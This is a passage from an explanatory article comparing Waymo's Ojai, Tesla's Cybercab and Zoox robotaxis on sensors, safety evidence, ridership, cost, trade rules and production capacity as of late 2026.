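At that meeting, on 3 December, Tesla said it had more than 1,000 Cybercabs in Texas, but not how many were carrying passengers. Tesla builds the cars in Texas, so the total may include new ones not yet in service. The total is about the same as NHTSA's estimate from three months earlier, but both numbers are too rough to show whether the fleet has stopped growing.

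| | Ojai | Cybercab | Zoox vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger seats | 4 | 2 | 4, face to face |
| Steering wheel | Yes | No | No |
| Sensors | 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars | Cameras, without lidar or radar | Cameras, lidars and radars |
| Place of manufacture | Ningbo, China; driving equipment added in Arizona | Texas | Hayward, California |
| Cost | About $111,500 to build (outside estimate) | $29,990 sale price plus $299 a month (November 2026); build cost not published | No published estimate |
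| Vehicles | 350–630 in service (estimate, October 2026) | More than 1,000 in Texas (Tesla, December 2026); number in service unknown | No current figure |
| Cities with public rides | San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Denver, San Diego; probably Las Vegas | Austin, Dallas | Las Vegas; San Francisco by waiting list |
| Fares | Free at first; open to all riders in the three launch cities since August 2026 | Paid since September 2026 | Paid in Las Vegas since August 2026; free in San Francisco |
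| Rides without staff on board | Yes | Apparently | Yes |

The Cybercab entry in the last row is an inference. The car has no steering wheel or pedals for an employee inside to use, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that staff move stuck vehicles remotely.

### Are cameras enough?

Tesla's Cybercab drives with cameras alone, while Waymo and Zoox also use lidar and radar. The companies disagree partly about cost, but mostly about whether the extra sensors make a vehicle safer.

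#### The case for cameras alone

People drive mainly by sight, and engineers design signs, lane markings and traffic lights for people to see. Tesla therefore believes a computer with good cameras and enough training should be able to drive at least as well as a person. Tesla can train its software on video from the many cars it has already sold, and it pays for fewer parts in each new one.

Musk has also argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe. If radar detects an obstacle and the cameras don't, the software may rely on the wrong sensor and either brake for something that isn't there or ignore a real hazard.

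The best evidence for Tesla's approach comes from the December meeting, where the company claimed that its robotaxi fleet had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles and Musk said he knew of "zero injuries". At Waymo's rate of about seven injury-causing crashes over that distance, a fleet would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of having none.

Tesla's figures are better than Waymo's if they are complete and comparable, but neither is certain. Nobody outside Tesla has audited the figures, and Musk's statement covers only the injuries he knew about. The miles may come from easier roads than those in Waymo's comparison. Tesla's other robotaxis probably drove most of them, since the Cybercab had carried paying passengers for only three months.

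#### The case for lidar and radar

Waymo's strongest evidence for using lidar and radar is its safety record, which shows that a system with those sensors can drive very safely on city streets. The record doesn't show how much of that safety comes from the sensors, because Waymo also uses detailed maps, limits where its cars drive and suspends service in bad weather.

Crashes in poor visibility provide more direct evidence. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's supervised driving software after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of them killed a pedestrian. Radar might have helped in those conditions, but the crashes involved older software in cars with human drivers, so they don't establish how a Cybercab would perform in 2026.

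Musk is right that sensors can conflict, but that doesn't justify leaving out sensors such as radar. When a camera and a radar disagree, the software can detect that one of them may be wrong and slow the vehicle until the situation is clearer. With cameras alone, the software has to detect a poor view from the images themselves.

#### What extra sensors cannot fix

A Zoox vehicle with all three kinds of sensor drove into an active fire scene in 2026. It entered heavy smoke, braked hard while trying to steer away and stopped. A Zoox employee then guided it remotely so it could reverse out. Maxwell reported that Zoox recalled its whole fleet in July over a software problem that could stop the system from detecting heavy smoke and avoiding areas with poor visibility.

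Waymo has had similar trouble. One of its cars detected floodwater in San Antonio and drove into it anyway. Morrison wrote in July that NHTSA had found a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers. In some of these cases the software responded badly to things it had detected, so better sensors would not have prevented the mistakes.

These failures support Tesla's view that the software matters most, but they aren't a reason to remove the backup sensors, because a system that sometimes misjudges what it detects won't do better by detecting less. On present evidence, keeping lidar and radar is safer, although cameras alone may prove good enough.

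Las Vegas could provide a better test if all three companies carry passengers there, because they would be driving in the same weather and on many of the same streets. But Zoox had driven only 3 million miles across all its markets by November, which is too few for a precise comparison. Human drivers would average about 12 injury-causing crashes over that distance, so a few more or fewer crashes would change the result considerably.

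### How they compare on the main measures

#### Passengers carried today

As a company, Waymo is well ahead of Zoox in ridership. By November, Zoox had carried nearly 1 million passengers in its four markets, according to Focal News' *Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service to Downtown Las Vegas and Arts District* (2026). Waymo was already providing about 500,000 paid rides a week in May, or about a million every two weeks.

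Most of those rides were in Jaguars, however, so the Ojai's own lead is much less certain. If Waymo's Ojai fleet grew steadily from 100 vans in June to about 600 in early December and each van gave 125 rides a week, the Ojai has provided roughly 1.1 million rides in six months, which is close to Zoox's total. The real figure could be lower, because vans in new cities such as Denver are probably less busy. Tesla has not published a total for the Cybercab, so it cannot be reliably ranked against the other two.

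#### Cost

The Cybercab is almost certainly the cheapest of the three, but nobody outside Tesla knows by how much. Klender (2026) reported in *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* that buyers must also pay $299 a month for a subscription, with the first month included. The purchase price and subscription together come to about $47,600 over five years.

We can't infer the Cybercab's manufacturing cost from its sale price, because Tesla could sell early cars at a loss and recover some of it through subscriptions, or profit on both. Tesla has also offered very few to private owners so far. In October, every Cybercab was going into Tesla's own fleet, according to Hogan's *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*. Musk said in December that Tesla would sell "a few" that month, though it hadn't finished the software that would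 let owners recover a stuck car.

If a Cybercab cost Tesla $29,990 to build and lasted 300,000 miles, the vehicle would cost 10 cents a mile, compared with 37 cents for an Ojai. Even if it cost twice as much to build, that would rise to 20 cents. But the Cybercab carries half as many people as the Ojai, and these figures exclude cleaning, insurance and remote staff.

Leaving out lidar and radar accounts for only a small part of that gap. Outside estimates put all the Ojai's driving equipment at about $25,000, or 8 cents a mile over 300,000 miles, and that includes cameras and computers, which Tesla needs too. The tariff on each Ojai is nearly twice that amount, so Tesla may save more from its factory's location than from omitting lidar and radar.

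Zoox has not published the cost of its vehicle. The cost per vehicle is probably high, because Zoox developed an unusual design and has so far built few vehicles. Its fares may not be low either. CarScoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026) warned that a ride could cost more than an Uber.

#### Exposure to trade rules

Only the Ojai faces the tariff on Chinese electric cars and the import ban that Congress may pass. Tesla and Zoox are American-owned and build their vehicles in the United States. They may have to pay duty on foreign parts and must comply with the connected-vehicle rule, but those are much smaller problems than losing access to the whole vehicle.

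#### Ability to scale

Zoox's Hayward plant can reportedly make up to 10,000 vehicles a year, four times what the exemption allows. Zoox has also leased two nearby buildings totaling more than 350,000 square feet. Unless Congress or NHTSA changes the rules, the extra capacity will be of little use before mid-2028. Zoox also needs state permission to charge for rides in new places. Nevada has given it a permit for up to 1,000 vehicles.

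Tesla has the most ambitious production target, at one Cybercab every ten seconds. A factory running nonstop at that rate would make more than 3 million a year. It would use up a 2,500-vehicle exemption in seven hours, so the target depends on NHTSA accepting Tesla's certification or changing the standards. Tesla gave no date for reaching that rate, and the number of cars it has put in Texas is a better measure of progress than the target.

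Waymo's target of 20,000 robotaxis by the end of 2027 is also far above its current fleet. But Waymo has more experience than its rivals in running thousands of vehicles across many cities, and it can add Ojais without a federal exemption. It has already imported thousands of vans, so it has the best chance of growing quickly in the next few months. After that, Tesla may have the advantage if it keeps its certification, since Waymo could lose its supply from China before the Hyundai is ready.
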